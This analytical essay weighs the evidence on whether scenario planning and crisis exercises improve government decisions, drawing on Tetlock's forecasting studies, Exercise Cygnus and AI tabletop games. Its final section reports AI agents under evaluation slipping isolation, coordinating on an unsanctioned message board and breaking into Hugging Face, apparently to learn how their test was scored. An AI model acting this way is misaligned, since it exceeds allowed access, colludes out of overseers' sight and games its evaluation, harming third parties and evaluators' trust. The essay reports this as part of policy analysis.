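Researchers need a standard, such as consistency, to show that judgement has improved. People often choose differently when the same facts are worded as gains or as losses, which psychologists call framing bias. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning reduced this bias in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so they may only have felt better about their choices.

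Accuracy is a harder standard to meet, and Philip Tetlock found that scenarios could make forecasts less accurate. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, recounts the experiment from Tetlock's book. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then asked them to consider many detailed paths, involving separatist election victories, referendum results, recessions and degrees of acrimony, and to give each a probability. The totals now averaged 158%.

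The experts who usually forecast best did worst in the exercise, and their probabilities totalled 209% on average. Tetlock calls them foxes because they draw on many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected, and the exercise led people to assign higher probabilities to events that did not happen.

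Rescaling probabilities to total 100% does not remove the distortion caused by imagining scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives Canada a 25% chance of breaking up and a 75% chance of surviving. She then imagines four ways it could break up and gives each 15%, while leaving survival at 75%, for a total of 135%. Dividing every figure by 1.35 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the chance of a break-up at 44%, up from her original 25%, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. If Canada survives, her Brier score worsens from 0.06 to 0.20. Similarly, after Tetlock's foxes adjusted their answers to total 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

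Tetlock later helped test something close to a remedy. In the first year of the IARPA forecasting tournament, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. The scenario training encouraged people to imagine more futures but warned them not to let the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

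Forecasters with scenario training were modestly more accurate than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were modestly more accurate still. On Brier's original scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, people who worked alone averaged 0.44 in a question's first week without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year.

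This is the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve judgement, because the researchers assigned people at random and scored them against real events. Scenarios may help when people are warned about the error Tetlock's foxes made, though Mellers and colleagues did not test the warning separately. The questions stayed open for only about three months on average, and the forecasters took a short interactive course rather than playing a crisis game. A government that mainly wants better estimates should probably teach its officials probability first.

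### How far to trust a role play

Exercises in which officials play a cabinet are rather different from these experiments. Järvensivu, Räisänen and Hukkinen (2021) reviewed research on simulation exercises in *A simulation exercise for incorporating long-term path dependencies in urgent decision-making*. They mention studies in which exercises changed what participants knew about responding to an emergency, and how they saw their teamwork, their training and the risks of their jobs. Those findings would be useful to a fire service, but they don't show whether ministers who have rehearsed will make better choices.

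AI exercises have had even less testing. Their organisers chose the players, and no similar group tackled the same crisis without a game. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the Intelligence Rising facilitators' recollections in 2024, a separate evaluation of the participants was still to come. One of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. If players leave more worried, the game has achieved that purpose, but this isn't evidence that the worry is justified. The facilitators themselves became much more concerned about an AI race over the four years, which may be because they learned something or because watching a race 43 times affected them.

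Facilitators can also steer players without meaning to. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Participants developed dramatically different scenarios when researchers first gave them real but one-sided views of business conditions. The expert who briefs players at the start of a "Day After" exercise could have a similar effect by talking more about China than about a software fault.

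The script also limits what players can show. Järvensivu and colleagues note that most exercise organisers fix the story in advance and let it get worse whatever the players do. If a fictional cabinet's second plan seems to work no better than its first, the reason may be that the organisers had already decided what would happen.

Players also know that nobody will die and no voter will punish them, which could make them bolder than real ministers. Some roles are hard to play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. When a player acting as president bullies an AI company, this may reflect the player's opinion of that president's party more than what a president would do.

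Exercises are usually defended as a way to find questions, not to estimate outcomes. This defence seems right for many of the decision gaps in the published reports. The Robot Insurgency player who doubted that the telephones would still work made a good point, however unrepresentative the group was. If players suspect that no minister has the legal power to shut down a data centre, a lawyer can check the statute, whether or not the players behaved realistically.

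The defence does not apply to claims about how people will behave. "Cabinets will bypass legal review if they fear China" is a prediction, and a two-hour game with a few dozen volunteers is poor evidence for it. Reports on exercises often list both kinds of finding together.

The defence also does not show that a game is the best way to find questions. Five experts with a copy of the emergency plan might find as many gaps in a day without role-playing. A government could test this by giving the same plan to several pairs of similar groups, with one group in each pair playing through a crisis and the other criticising the plan. Assessors who did not know which group had produced which list would then check how many of the gaps were real. RAND has run its AI games hundreds of times, so a trial like this would add little to the cost.

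### Whether governments act on the results

Researchers seldom go back to see what happened after a scenario project. *Making scenario interventions matter* (Cairns and Wright) cites a review of 23 projects from 2003 to 2014 in which local people helped write the scenarios. The reviewers found effects lasting more than a year in only two. The European Environment Agency drew on 52 pieces of research and warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the information is irrelevant, the right people do not support the work, or the organisation has no proper place for it. Many companies also fail to apply the lessons of scenario planning to their strategic decisions, according to *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Phadnis, 2025).

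Organisers do not always try to measure whether scenario exercises improve decisions. Järvensivu and colleagues persuaded Helsinki's top politicians and senior experts to spend half a day on urgent climate decisions with long-term consequences, a format close to what an exercise on gradual disempowerment would need. They judged the exercise mostly by whether it gave participants a good opportunity to learn, not by what the city did next.

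British pandemic planning is much better documented. In October 2016, more than 950 people from central and local government, the health service and the emergency services took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans, policies and capabilities were not sufficient for a pandemic of that severity. They were particularly worried about social care, which would have to look after patients discharged early from hospital.

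The government acted on some of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. It set up a board to oversee the work, and officials drafted emergency legislation that later helped them write the Coronavirus Act 2020 quickly. But much of the remaining work stalled when officials had to prepare for leaving the European Union without an agreement, and by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the lessons. It did not publish the report on Cygnus until that October, so for four years few people outside government could ask what had become of the others.

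Cygnus therefore changed what the government did, but only slightly. The exercise also had a flaw that full follow-through would not have fixed. Its scenario began after influenza had spread widely, so players had to cope with sickness and death but never had to decide whether to stop the virus early.

National strategy had the same flaw. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was designed for influenza and paid too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading. As a result, the country was badly prepared for mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

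More scenarios would not have been enough, though, because officials had already rehearsed a closer match to COVID-19. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, covered an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed protective equipment, contact tracing and restrictions on movement. But Alice was much smaller than Cygnus, and national strategy stayed focused on influenza. Someone has to be responsible for changing the main plan when the findings of a minor exercise contradict it.

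The inquiry also recommended that the UK hold a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and that the government be required to publish the findings and a plan for acting on them. A government could apply the same rule to its AI exercises. Parliament could then count how many lessons the government had still not acted on a year later, which would be better evidence than participants' opinions of the exercise.

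### Whether people end up better off

Even with the whole record of Exercise Cygnus, nobody can work out how many lives it saved, because we can't observe what would have happened in Britain without it. Companies offer more cases to compare. A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may be more able to afford scenario planning.

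Famous successes are also weak evidence that scenario exercises improve decisions. The Mont Fleur scenarios, which explored South Africa's future after apartheid, are among the most admired in the field. Cairns and Wright doubt that they did the population much lasting good, and point to the country's decline in an international ranking of perceived corruption. That decline is weak evidence too, since many other things affect how a country fares. Shell's good preparation for the 1973 oil crisis is a single case, and firms whose scenarios failed them have less reason to write about the experience.

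### Which dangers get attention

An exercise could also do harm by making officials neglect other issues. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that stories about AI's future narrow the choices governments consider. It compares three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen calls for faster technological progress and regards regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants technology to serve marginalised communities and people to be able to refuse harmful systems, even technically feasible ones.

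Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that warnings of extinction shift attention to speculative dangers and favour control by experts over democratic debate. Meanwhile, AI is already used in policing, health care and finance with little democratic oversight. They also criticise the opposite camp, where some treat present harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile.

The criticism is partly fair to official scenarios. Players in the large exercises act as a fictional cabinet responding to rogue agents or engineered viruses, while the story of a woman repeatedly rejected by a landlords' algorithm appears in a Canadian comic strip. Even the slowest British scenario assumes that AI becomes much more capable. Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crisis scenarios with the British set and found that most of theirs fitted a world closer to the British "Take-Off" scenario than to "Slow Burn".

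Defenders can reply that governments already learn about present harms from complaints, court cases and official statistics, and that scenarios are most useful for dangers that don't yet appear in those sources. Preparing for future dangers can also help with present harms. For example, if the welfare ministry's contract lets its staff inspect the supplier's model, they can do so when a claimant is wrongly refused as well as in a future crisis.

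The evidence for the charge is also limited. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text from each camp, which shows what each camp argues for but not what any government dropped as a result. They also say that research on present harms informed the European Union's AI Act, so warnings of catastrophe evidently did not keep those harms out of the law.

But senior officials have little time, and an afternoon on superintelligence leaves less of it for other problems. A government could answer much of the criticism by reserving some sessions in each series for a harm that is already happening. For example, ministers could play through a year in which wrongful refusals of benefits rise too slowly for any single week to look like a crisis.

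### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Exercises had partly rehearsed this kind of incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

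Some of this resembles Robot Insurgency, in which agents also acted without human orders and attacked other people's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation likewise began with a laboratory that might have lost control of its AI. But the fictional agents killed people, and players never learned why. The real agents appear to have been looking for information about a test, and they came from an evaluation meant to measure what they could do safely.

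This is weak evidence of success, because organisers and others have written dozens of AI crisis stories, and one of them was bound to look prescient eventually. If 30 scenarios each had an independent 5% chance of resembling some real event within a year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. People also judge the resemblance afterwards, when they know which details to look for. The exercises did well if judged on unauthorised cooperation between agents, but badly if judged on motive.

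If the scenario had not matched events at all, that would have proved just as little, because a list of who can authorise a shutdown would have been equally useful in July even if it came from a game about killer robots.

It would be more informative to know whether people who had rehearsed responded better than similar people who had not. METR's investigation was about the agents, so it does not answer this. Researchers could still ask the officials and company staff who dealt with the break-in whom they called first, what they lacked, and whether anything they did came from an exercise. Their answers would be evidence about decisions, though from only one case.
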